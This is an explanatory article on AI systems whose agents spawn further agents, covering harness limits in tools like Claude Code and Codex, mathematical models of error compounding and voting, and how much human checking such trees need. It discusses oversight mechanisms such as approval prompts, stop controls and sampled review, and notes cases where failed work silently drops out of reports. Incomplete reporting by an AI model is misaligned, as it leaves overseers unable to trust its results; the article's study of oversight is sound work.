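# Output quality and human oversight in AI systems whose agents create further agents

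## How agents that create further agents work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running code or searching the web, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. Some agents can also start further agents, give each a part of the task, and combine their results. If those agents can start agents too, the work forms a tree, and the agent at the top receives the person's request and returns a single answer. Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, can both start agents by default. When they do, the user may receive a single page of results based on the work of dozens of agents, most of whose output no person has read.

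An agent that creates another is the parent, and the agent it creates is the child, called a "subagent" in many sources. The root agent takes the task from a person. A leaf agent does its task without creating children. Spawning means creating a child while the task is running. Depth is the number of layers below the root, and fan-out is the number of children that one parent creates.

### Models, harnesses and context windows

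A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the software that runs tools and prepares the model's inputs. For example, if the model's output contains a request to run a test, the harness runs it, adds the result to the session record, and sends that record back to the model as input for the next step. The harness also holds the permissions and limits. It is the natural place for them because a model may disregard a written instruction but cannot use a tool that the harness has taken away.

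Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one step. The instructions, the task and the record of earlier actions all have to fit inside it.

That record grows quickly. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a programmer adding a feature to a large codebase, where side tasks keep appearing, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins. Every file the agent reads stays in the window, slows later responses and adds to the cost. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a session full of test logs and command output can also become less reliable, because the useful information gets buried. A child agent can avoid these problems by doing the side task in its own window and returning a short report, and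 several children can work at the same time. Both companies sell these tools, and they are giving reasons for the design rather than measurements of its benefits.

### One task through the cycle

Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* uses the example of a request to check every route handler in a web application for missing authentication checks. A route handler is the code that answers one kind of request to the site, and a handler without an authentication check may let unauthorized users in.

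The root agent looks through the code and chooses a decomposition, a way of splitting the task. Here it might sort the files into four groups. It then writes instructions for four children. These instructions matter because an ordinary child in Claude Code starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's documentation. It sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the parent has already read. It works from the parent's message, usually along with the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. If the user mentioned an hour ago that one group of pages must stay open to the public, and the parent leaves that out, the child has no way of knowing. The exception is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation.

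The harness starts the four children, and each works through its own loop. One of them may find ten suspicious handlers and spawn a child for each to test whether the suspicion holds. Anthropic recommends nesting for this kind of task. Those ten report to their parent, which condenses their reports into one summary for the root agent. The root agent combines four such summaries into the answer, so its information about any single handler has been summarized twice.

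Coordinating child agents takes extra work. Xiang and colleagues show a trace from a large software migration in which the parent agent made twelve calls just to wait for children and tried fourteen times to create them, hitting the limit on open threads three times. They chose the trace to motivate a rival design in which one agent handles nested subtasks itself, so it illustrates the overhead but doesn't show how common it is.

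### Who decides the shape of the tree

In many systems, the developer lays out the agents in advance, for instance one that plans, one that writes code and one that tests, and the work always follows the same path between them. The number of agents is known beforehand and anyone can inspect the layout, but the layout cannot adapt when one part of a task turns out to be much larger than expected.

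In a looser design, the root agent chooses its children at run time, but those children cannot delegate. In full recursion, every agent can, like the root, either do its task or split it again.

*ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024) was an early paper presenting full recursion as a general method, and it was released with a toolkit. According to the paper, most existing toolkits supported only layouts fixed by a person, and two, AutoGPT and XAgent, allowed a single level of delegation. Earlier recursive systems had relied on extra training or on worked examples in the prompt. ReDel instead gave the model a tool for delegating. In one version of the tool, the parent stops until the child returns its result. In the other, the parent keeps working and collects the result later with a separate "wait" call, but it may never make that call.

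Zhu and colleagues tested the toolkit on roughly 100 to 300 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, the recursive system scored 0.494 on questions that require many Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.394 for a single agent. It also completed 20.3% of a set of web tasks, compared with the single agent's 16.2%. On travel planning, it met more of the common-sense requirements but fewer of the hard constraints (9.5% against 18.8%). Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower score to a scoring script that rejected entries such as "packed lunch". Both systems had the same model and tools, but a tree of agents can use more tokens on a task, so the differences may not be due to delegation alone.

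Their description of two failures is probably the more lasting contribution. In overcommitment, an agent takes on a task that is too big for it, fills its context window, and may lose the original request; it then summarizes whatever is left in the window instead of answering. In undercommitment, an agent does no work and passes the whole task to a child, which passes it on again, until the chain reaches the depth limit or runs out of time. On the web tasks, Zhu and colleagues put GPT-4o's rate of overcommitment at 31.3% and of undercommitment at 44.8%. For the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, the rates were 54.6% and 17.7%, so the stronger model delegated more, sometimes to no purpose. These rates are rough because the count treated every tree of two or fewer agents as overcommitted, even when the task needed only one child. The models are also more than two years old, so newer ones may fail in the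 same ways but probably at different rates.

### Spawning by tool call and by script

An agent usually spawns another through a structured tool call. The model's output names the spawning tool and gives the instructions, and the harness starts the child. The child's final report then enters the parent's context window, without the searches, false starts and reasoning that led to it. The parent can respond to each report, for example by sending a follow-up question or spawning another child to check a doubtful claim. However, many detailed reports can fill the parent's context window, even though delegation is meant to save space there.

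Alternatively, the parent writes a script, a short program that spawns the children when it runs. In the design that Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, describe, the parent uses tool calls for one to five items and a script for anything larger. Their example is a document with 1,772 entries, where a loop in the script starts one child per entry. The parent receives only the script's combined output once all the children have finished, and their reasoning, tool calls and file changes stay invisible to it. (On a test of long documents this design scored 81%, against 72% for a single coding agent with the same model.)

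Claude Code has a version of this called dynamic workflows, in which the children's results stay in the script's variables and only the final answer reaches the parent. A script helps oversight because a person can read it before it runs, and the parent does not have to keep track of what to do next after forty reports. But a script can also leave failed work out of its final answer without reporting the omission. Anthropic's sample script for the authentication audit spawns one agent per file. If a person stops one of those agents, or it hits an unrecoverable error, its result is an empty value, and the last line of the script removes empty values before returning the list. A file that no agent finished auditing is therefore missing from the results. The progress view still shows the failure, and a more careful script would count the missing files and report them.

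### How the tree grows and what limits it

If every parent has the same fan-out *b* and the tree has depth *d*, the number of agents is 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. With a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 3, that makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents, 64 of them leaf agents. Adding one more layer brings the total to 341, while raising the fan-out to 5 at depth 3 gives 156. Each agent also has to read its own input, so when children share background material, every one of them reads it again.

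Depth limits curb this growth and end chains of undercommitted agents. In the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex allowed a depth of 1 by default, with at most six agent threads open at once. OpenAI's reason was that greater depth can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, which uses more tokens, time and computing resources and makes runs less predictable. By September, OpenAI's published list of settings no longer included a depth setting, only a cap on spawned threads open at once. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default, the same number as the system of Lumer and colleagues. An ordinary child agent at the limit loses the spawning tool and must do its task itself.

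Caps on breadth vary more. OpenClaw, another program for running agents, limits each agent to five active children by default, to keep a single parent from creating too many at once. Claude Code instead limits the whole session, so once 20 children are running, further spawning by tool call fails until one finishes. It does not limit the total number spawned over a session. Its workflows run up to 16 agents at once by default and 1,000 in all, and the limit of 1,000 is there to stop runaway loops. A warning appears when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on track to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. A setting called "ultracode", which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, removes both that warning and the limit of 20 running children.

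None of these caps limits token use directly, since a few agents can run for a very long time. Codex has a token budget for that purpose, shared by all agents in a session, according to *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026), an outside guide based on OpenAI's public code repository. Each token the model writes counts in full and each token it reads counts as a tenth, so a step that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 uses 7,000 tokens of the budget. When the budget runs out, each agent can finish its current response before it aborts, so ten agents writing 2,000 tokens each could overshoot by about 20,000. The root agent also aborts, which may leave no agent to combine the finished parts or list the unfinished ones.

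Vaughan also cites a bug report from a Codex user whose agents opened 248 sessions in two days and used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would. One user's complaint is weak evidence about typical use, but it shows why a cap on threads alone may not be enough.

### What output quality covers

The most obvious aspect of output quality is correctness. If the audit lists a handler as unprotected, that handler should be unprotected. Completeness is separate, because an audit can be right about every handler it mentions and still have skipped a directory. Completeness is also harder to judge from the answer alone, since nothing in it shows what is missing.

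Splitting the work makes it especially hard to keep the parts consistent. In the design of Lumer and colleagues, sibling agents share no memory and cannot communicate, so two of them may apply different but defensible ideas of what counts as an authentication check. When child agents write code instead of reading it, their edits can conflict, so OpenAI advises more caution with parallel writing. Maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the result later, matters most for software. Four child agents might repair the same fault in four different ways, which could make the code harder to maintain even if all four repairs pass the tests.

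Output quality also depends on agents reporting gaps honestly. If an agent reports "58 of 64 files checked, six failed", its answer is incomplete but usable, because the reader knows where to look. The same findings without that sentence are much more dangerous. In a tree of agents, each agent that summarizes the findings on their way up has to keep the gap in its summary. Claude Code tries to preserve this information in some cases. For example, when a server error cuts off a child whose report the parent is waiting for, the parent receives whatever text the child had produced, with a note that the task is unfinished.

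### Where people come in

A person can approve the plan before any child agent starts. For a workflow, the command-line version of Claude Code shows the planned phases and lets the user read the full script. How often it does this depends on the permission mode, from every run in manual mode to never in the mode that bypasses permissions.

A finer control is to have the harness hold back particular actions, such as deleting a file, until a person approves them. In both Claude Code and Codex, a child's request appears in the main session, labeled with the agent it came from. The person must then judge an action by an agent whose work they have probably not been following. If the user grants a child a permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main conversation. Agents cannot give this approval to one another. A child's report reaches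 its parent under a header stating that any claim of approval in the report carries no authority from the user.

A person reviews the work after it is done, by inspecting the combined answer or opening the records of individual agents. With 64 leaf agents, few people will read everything, but they can read a sample, preferably chosen at random. Sampling is better for judging the general standard of the work than for finding rare faults. If four of the 64 outputs are bad, a random sample of eight misses all four about 58% of the time.

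Finally, a person can stop a run, or a single agent within it. Claude Code allows both from its progress view, although some agents' processes may keep running for a while afterwards. The only other input a user can give during a workflow is answers to permission requests, so anyone who wants to approve one stage before the next begins has to run each stage as a separate workflow. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's hosted service, the web sidebar shows what each child agent is doing but has no control for stopping or redirecting one.

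## Mathematical models of how errors build up across layers

Delegation lets a system take on work that would not fit in one context window, but each extra agent can introduce mistakes. Mathematical models help to weigh these two effects. They simplify heavily, so the main task in interpreting them is to identify which assumption drives each result.

### What depth adds

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model in which an agent can call itself on a subtask and the child returns only its answer. The paper compares what the agent can compute with a context window of a given size under different limits on how deeply these calls can nest.

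An agent that never delegates and never clears its context window soon runs out of room. If it periodically summarizes its record, it can reuse the space and solve any problem whose working notes fit in the window, however long the work takes. Yang and colleagues prove that neither another way of managing a single context nor a tree of agents with a fixed maximum depth can do better. A tree of unlimited depth can exceed this limit and carry out computations exponentially long in the size of the window, because the unfinished work of all the waiting parents is stored outside the window. One example is determining who wins from a given Go position on a board of any size.

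These results concern what is possible in principle. The required depth may be exponential, the tree may solve the same subtask many times, and each agent's window must hold whatever input it has to read. Claude Code's trees stop at three layers by default, so the fixed-depth result applies to them. One agent with good summaries could solve the same problems, apart from constant factors in window size. The practical advantages of such trees must come from something else, such as speed or shorter contexts.

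The proofs also assume a model that carries out each step correctly. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to evaluate positions on a 4×4 Go board by recursion, it reproduced 91.8% of the correct search records when they were about as long as those in training, but only 38.5% of longer ones. (Two methods confined to a single context managed 1.0% and 5.6% on the longer ones.)

### The compounding formula

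Suppose a tree has *n* agents and each gets its part wrong with probability *p*. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* parts are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Treating this as the chance that the whole task fails assumes that errors are independent, every agent has the same error rate, nobody repairs a mistake, and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong.

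At an error rate of 1% per agent, the earlier example of a tree with 85 agents (fan-out 4, depth 3) fails 1 − 0.99^85 ≈ 57% of the time. With one more layer, the tree has 341 agents and fails 97% of the time. A checker is anything that tests an output before it moves on. If a checker catches 90% of mistakes and the agents repair every one it catches, the error rate per agent falls to 0.1%. The 85-agent tree then fails about 8% of the time, and the 341-agent tree 29%.

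In this formula, depth affects the risk only by changing the number of agents, so 85 agents in a single layer would have the same risk. A single agent that did all 85 parts, with a 1% chance of error on each, would also fail 57% of the time, so the formula doesn't favor using one agent. Delegation changes the risk only if it changes the error rates or adds new kinds of error.

Splitting a task among several agents may well lower error rates. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate at each step as a base rate plus an amount that grows with the number of steps already taken. For example, if the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points per step, one agent taking 100 steps makes at least one mistake about 45% of the time. Ten agents taking ten steps each make at least one mistake between them about 14% of the time, because each agent starts again at the base rate.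 The evidence for a steady rise is indirect, because the paper estimates the base rate and the slope from a curve of overall accuracy, not from errors at individual steps.

Error rates can also differ between agents, and then the average doesn't reliably predict how often the tree fails. If 84 agents never err and one errs 85% of the time, the average is still 1%, but the tree fails 85% of the time. A single checker on the weak agent would help more than light checking everywhere.

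### Losses at each handoff

Delegation also adds errors that a lone agent can't make. A parent may write a brief that its child misunderstands, and a child's report may leave out something important. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates the loss from each using public records of agent runs.

To model errors in the briefs, He replaced the number of agents in the compounding formula with the number of handoffs. From 1,012 runs of five multi-agent systems, already labeled for coordination failures, He estimated that 6.1% of briefs go off target. At that rate, at least one of the 84 briefs in the 85-agent tree would almost certainly be off target.

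The evidence for the formula is weak, however. The failure rate clearly rose with the number of handoffs in only one system, Magentic. In three of the others, the number of handoffs barely varied, and most failures in He's fit are due to something else. Runs that go wrong also tend to loop and log more handoffs, so part of the correlation may come from failures causing handoffs. According to He, this bias makes the estimated effect of depth an upper bound.

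For the reports, He estimates that an item has a 57% chance of surviving one summary. With both losses, each added layer keeps about 54% of the findings (0.571 × 0.939), so a tree three layers deep would deliver about 15% of what a single agent reading everything would. That is probably too pessimistic for something like the authentication audit. He counted an item as surviving if the agent's next turn mentioned it after a web search, and an agent has good reason to ignore many search results. A child agent told to report every unprotected handler should lose far fewer findings.

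Depth also has a benefit in this model. The root's context is the only one that lasts for the whole run, so an error that enters it stays there. In the 85-agent tree, the root reads four reports instead of 64, so errors have fewer chances to enter its context. Weighing this benefit against the losses, He puts the best depth at one or two layers below the root for typical values.

### Errors with a common cause

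Independence is the least realistic of the four assumptions. Agents in a tree often run on the same model and work from the same instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

The effect of shared errors depends on how the system uses the agents' outputs. If every part has to be right, a common cause makes failures rarer but larger. In the extreme case where all 85 agents err together or not at all, the tree fails 1% of the time instead of 57%, but when it fails, every agent's output is wrong. Shared errors make checking and voting less effective, because both depend on one agent being right where another is wrong. If a checker misses the 30% of workers' mistakes that come from blind spots it shares with them, and catches 90% of the rest, it catches 63% overall. The tree then fails about 27% of the time, instead of the 8% expected if the checker caught 90% of all mistakes.

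*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for votes. If the correlation between voters is γ, then *n* of them are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent voters, in terms of how sharply the vote concentrates. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten. A large enough majority still finds the right answer if the shared influence only adds noise. But if it makes most agents wrong on some questions, the majority stays wrong on those however many agents vote.

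Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models tend to make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though some of that gap may come from including weaker models in the vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) has a cleaner comparison because its three models were each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, voting should have raised accuracy to about 91%, but it fell short, and the errors of one pair had a correlation of 0.689. The paper attributes many of the shared failures to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading retrieved evidence, a problem that using models from different companies would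 not fix.

### Failed repairs and false alarms

The 8% figure assumed that every caught mistake gets fixed and that the checker never objects to good work. Without those assumptions, the error rate per agent after checking is

*p*(1 − *d*) + *pd*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*fg*,

where *d* is the share of mistakes the checker catches, *r* the share of those that the agents repair properly, *f* the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly flags, and *g* the chance that reworking a correct output spoils it.

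A failed repair does as much harm as a missed error. If 70% of repairs succeed, a checker that catches 90% of mistakes removes only 63% of them, and the 85-agent tree again fails about 27% of the time. If the checker also flags 5% of correct outputs, and reworking spoils 2% of those, the failure rate rises to 33%. On average, this checker would raise about four false alarms per run and catch less than one real mistake, so a person reading its warnings might soon stop taking them seriously.

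Delegation can make errors harder to fix, because the parent often doesn't know that something went wrong. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), agents answered questions by searching the web, and some sites refused them access. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for systems that had to delegate and 52% for systems that could choose whether to. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but a parent learns of it only if the child reports it. The affected questions may have differed between setups, so some of the gap may have other causes.

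How strict a checker should be depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to approve or reject a case. Their measure of loss fell from 60.25 with a simple majority to 52.50 when they set the number of approvals required according to the harm from each kind of error, even with a method that treated the errors as independent.

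### When one good answer is enough

Some tasks don't need every part to be right. If 85 agents each try to prove the same theorem, one correct proof is enough. If *n* agents each succeed independently with probability *s*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, which is the compounding formula with success in place of failure. Adding agents therefore raises the chance of success. With *s* at only 5%, at least one of 85 agents succeeds about 99% of the time.

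The system still has to select the right answer from the agents' attempts. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the vote was right only 84.3% of the time. Where a mechanical checker exists, such as a program that verifies proofs, it can close that gap. Attempts also fail together on hard problems, so adding agents usually helps less than the formula predicts.

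Many other tasks fall between these extremes. An audit with one wrong entry in 64 is still useful, and for such work the expected number of mistakes, *np*, may matter more than the chance of at least one. In the 85-agent tree with a 1% error rate per agent, the expected number is 0.85.

### A bound for a parent that checks its children

Error amplification is a measure of how much more often errors occur or survive with several agents than with one. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, defines it as the group's probability of failure divided by a single agent's, and derives a limit for it. The chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. So *n* unchecked agents fail with probability at most *np*, and the amplification is at most *n*. If a hub, here a parent that sees all the outputs, detects and removes a share *d*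 of the errors, the limit becomes

*n*(1 − *d*).

In Banu's example, three coding agents each err 10% of the time. Without review, the group fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as a single agent. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers that ratio to about 1.43.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report amplification of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the run records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates, and both exceed Banu's limit, which is at most 4 because the main experiments used at most four agents. Even with the nine agents used in a side experiment, the limit would be below 17.2. Dividing one figure by the other therefore does not show that the coordinator catches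 about 74% of errors. Banu also warns against reading the figures as values of *n* or *d*.

The success rates in the same study allow a fairer test. A single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent agents on 37.0% and agents with a coordinator on 46.3%, so the two multi-agent setups failed 1.18 and 1.01 times as often as the single agent. Both ratios are well within the limit of 3 or 4, but that limit is so loose that this is only weak evidence for the model. The exact compounding formula fits badly, since it predicts that three independent agents that each fail 53.4% of the time will fail on 90% of tasks, and the measured rate was 63%. A likely reason is that Banu's model gives each worker the same error rate on its part as a single agent has on the whole task. A part is usually easier than the whole task, and a single agent also has to get every part right. The model therefore predicts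 the direction of the effect correctly but can't be used to predict its size.

### Correcting errors by voting

A system can compare several agents' answers to the same step instead of inspecting an output. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) collect answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other.

Take the simple case where each vote is wrong with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer. For every sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. The mirror image has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

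1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*),

and a task of *s* steps finishes without error with that probability raised to the power *s*.

The chance of finishing a task without errors rises very fast with *k*, the required lead in votes. At an error rate of one in a thousand steps, a million-step task would contain about a thousand errors without voting. A lead of two votes gives roughly a 35% chance of no errors, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the 85-agent tree, a lead of two would cut the failure rate from 57% to about 1%, provided that the errors were independent and a program could tell when two outputs agree.

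Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent chose a single move. Using the small model GPT-4.1 mini and a lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. It discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong.

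The task suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the strategy, so no agent had to work out a plan. Each step had one short correct answer, so a program could compare votes by exact match, and the next agent needed only the position of the disks and the last move. The correct moves were known in advance, so the team could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required vote lead before paying for the full run.

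Few tasks given to coding or research agents are like this. Two correct reports on the same bug may have almost no sentences in common, and there may be several good ways to split a project. Voting is also harder when each agent makes several moves at once, because two agents' votes agree only if their whole sequences match. The computation needed to reach a decision therefore grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

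Even here the errors were not fully independent. When the team ran 10,000 sample steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, though, more steps had two wrong first votes than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper reproduces for that step, the agents had misread which end of a list was the top of a peg. The right answer eventually won, but if the misreading had been more common than the right answer, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

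No agent in the main experiment created another. In a smaller test, the team had agents split multiplication problems recursively, to a depth of five, and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit multiplications and 95% of the six-digit ones. This setup is closer to the trees that coding agents build, although arithmetic also has exact answers.

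### Votes that pass through several layers

When votes feed into further votes, small differences in quality can decide the outcome. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyzes a deep tree in which each parent takes the majority of its children's votes and passes the result up. If each parent has three children that are slightly better than chance and make independent errors, the majority vote multiplies their edge over chance by 1.5. But messages between layers lose information. If a message preserves less than two-thirds of the edge, each layer loses more than the vote gains, and the result from a deep enough tree is almost no better than chance. If the children's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the vote multiplies the edge by only 1.25, and messages have to preserve more than 80% of the edge to keep it from shrinking at each layer.

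Other models have similar tipping points, including the one that *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits to the spread of a planted error. It is unclear how far to trust these models. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived how many others each agent must be able to communicate with to keep wrong hypotheses from spreading out of control. They then tested real agents on software debugging and scientific discovery tasks. The agreement with the theory was mixed, and some agents did not communicate with their neighbors at all.

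## Mathematical models of how much checking a tree of agents needs

The formulas so far mostly assume a checker that looks at every output. A program can often do that, but a person supervising a hundred or more agents has to choose what to read. Mathematical models can help with that choice, and with deciding which agents may take irreversible actions.

### Where a check prevents the most damage

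A tree with a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 3 has one root agent, 5 agents in the first layer, 25 in the second and 125 leaf agents. If the root agent decomposes its task wrongly, it can spoil all 125 leaf tasks. The same mistake can spoil 25 leaf tasks if a first-layer agent makes it and 5 if a second-layer agent does, while a leaf agent's mistake spoils only its own task.

If every agent makes a mistake of this kind 2% of the time, each layer causes the same expected damage, up to 2.5 leaf tasks. But the root has only one plan to review, while the leaf layer has 125 outputs. A person who reviewed all 31 plans and corrected every mistake in them would prevent up to three-quarters of the expected damage, with a fifth of the reviews needed to check every agent.

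Reviewing outputs is still necessary because it catches faults that reviewing the plan does not, such as a leaf agent misreading a file. Comparing the plan with the list of folders would reveal that the root agent in the authentication audit forgot a folder, but reading the leaf reports would not.

The figure of 125 is also an upper limit, since other agents may notice a bad instruction and correct for it. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced faults at individual steps of more than 100 workflows that a language model had planned for reasoning, mathematics and coding problems, and measured how much the final answer suffered. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often repaired faults in between. Steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable, but the number of steps directly fed by a given step made little or no difference,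 which counts against ranking checks by fan-out alone.

In a tree of agents, the root does the first and last steps, because it writes the plan and combines the reports. The results therefore favor checking the root's plan and final answer over checking the steps in between. But the workflows behind these results were not trees of agents spawning each other, and a child that sees only its parent's brief may be less likely to notice that the brief is wrong.

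Early reviews also require less reading. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model a person who can review a long piece of work only a fixed number of times. The longer the agent works alone, the further it drifts from what the person wants, and each review takes more effort as the work grows. They prove that in the best schedule, reviews start close together and the gaps between them never shrink. If reviewing took no effort, the gaps would be nearly equal.

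In one test, an agent built web pages in ten steps with three reviews. The average quality score was 7.74 out of 10 with reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6, and 6.58 with reviews after steps 7, 8 and 9. On a writing task, reviews after steps 1, 4 and 9 gave about the same quality as the three late ones but required 38% less reading. The reviewers were language models that had information about what the finished work should look like, so these tests are weak evidence about human reviewers.

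A review saves time when the error rate is above *c*/(*dL*), where *c* is the hours the review takes, *d* is the share of mistakes it catches, and *L* is the hours lost to each mistake that escapes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, an escaped error wastes 10 hours, and checking every line saves time once the error rate exceeds 4.5%. In the 125-leaf tree, suppose each spoiled leaf task wastes an hour and the reviewer catches every mistake. Spending six minutes on each leaf output then saves time only if more than 10% are faulty. Spending an hour on the root's plan saves time if the plan is wrong more than 0.8% of the time, assuming a wrong plan spoils every leaf task.

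### What a clean sample shows

If a share *p* of the leaf outputs is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all free of faults is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if reviewers check *n* random outputs and find no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

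If 300 sampled outputs are all clean, the upper limit on the fault rate is 1%, whether the tree produced 1,000 outputs or 100,000. The number of reviews therefore doesn't have to grow with the tree. The limit is somewhat tighter when the sample is a large part of the tree. In a tree with 125 leaf outputs, for example, 60 clean reviews are enough to rule out five or more faults (a rate of 4%), while the simple rule gives a limit of 5%.

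The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example with a target of 5%, which takes about 60 clean reviews if the reviewer catches every fault and about 120 if the reviewer catches half.

Showing that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 outputs, however, would take about 300,000 reviews that find no fault. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about safety tests. Finding no harm in 520 test cases is 77% as likely when the true rate of harm is 0.1% as when it is 0.05%, so the result barely helps to distinguish the two rates.

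### Samples from a few branches

These limits hold only if the reviewer draws outputs at random from the whole tree. It may be easier to open 30 of several hundred branches and read ten outputs in each, but outputs in the same branch share a parent, and one bad brief from that parent can spoil them all. So if the first output is clean, the other nine add less information than nine from other branches would.

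The usual correction, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for students taught in groups, has the same form as the earlier formula for correlated votes. It divides the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of outputs per branch and *ρ* is the correlation between faults in the same branch. With ten outputs per branch and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 outputs count as about 55. The limit on the fault rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. Reading more outputs from the same branches hardly helps, because at this correlation 30 branches can never count as more than 60 independent outputs. Reading one output from each of 300 branches would restore the full count.

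Using a corrected sample size in the 3/*n* rule gives only a rough answer. A fuller model, in which the fault rate varies between branches, gives a limit of about 3.4% for this example, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

A correlation of 0.5 is high by the standards of other fields. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, found a median correlation of 0.0185 between patients of the same medical practice across 112 measures. Copies of one language model may be much more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark and gave less information than two independent ratings. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*,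 found that agreement between agents that had not yet communicated was 0.51 on arithmetic problems and 0.97 on hard multiple-choice questions.

In those studies, though, the model or agents all answered the same question, while sibling agents usually work on different parts of a task. The siblings' faults may be less correlated, except where they come from the parent's brief. At a correlation of 0.1, the 300 outputs would count as 158 independent ones, and the limit would be 1.9%.

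The same arithmetic applies when several AI checkers replace a person. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven model families but were worth only about two independent votes.

### One reviewer's capacity

Suppose the tree with 125 leaf agents completes one run every hour, and a careful review of a leaf output takes five minutes. One person can review 12 outputs an hour, just under 10% of the run's total, and reviewing all 125 would take 11 people. Even if all 12 are clean, the fault rate could be as high as 22%. Reviewing a sample of 300 would take 25 hours, which the person could spread over many runs as long as the system and the kind of task stayed the same.

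In the same hour, a reviewer could check six plans at ten minutes each, the root's and those of the five agents below it. At the 2% error rate from earlier, correcting any errors in these plans would save up to five leaf tasks per run on average, compared with about a quarter of a task from correcting any errors in 12 leaf outputs.

Agents that need approval can face long delays well before the reviewer is fully occupied. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human attention as a queue. The queue stays stable only if the number of items arriving per hour, multiplied by the human time each one needs, is less than the time available. The average wait also depends on how much review times vary. Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 items an hour, items arrive at random, and review times have a standard deviation equal to their average. If nine items arrive an hour, each waits 15 minutes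 on average. At 11.4 items an hour, the average wait is 95 minutes, and at 12 it grows without limit.

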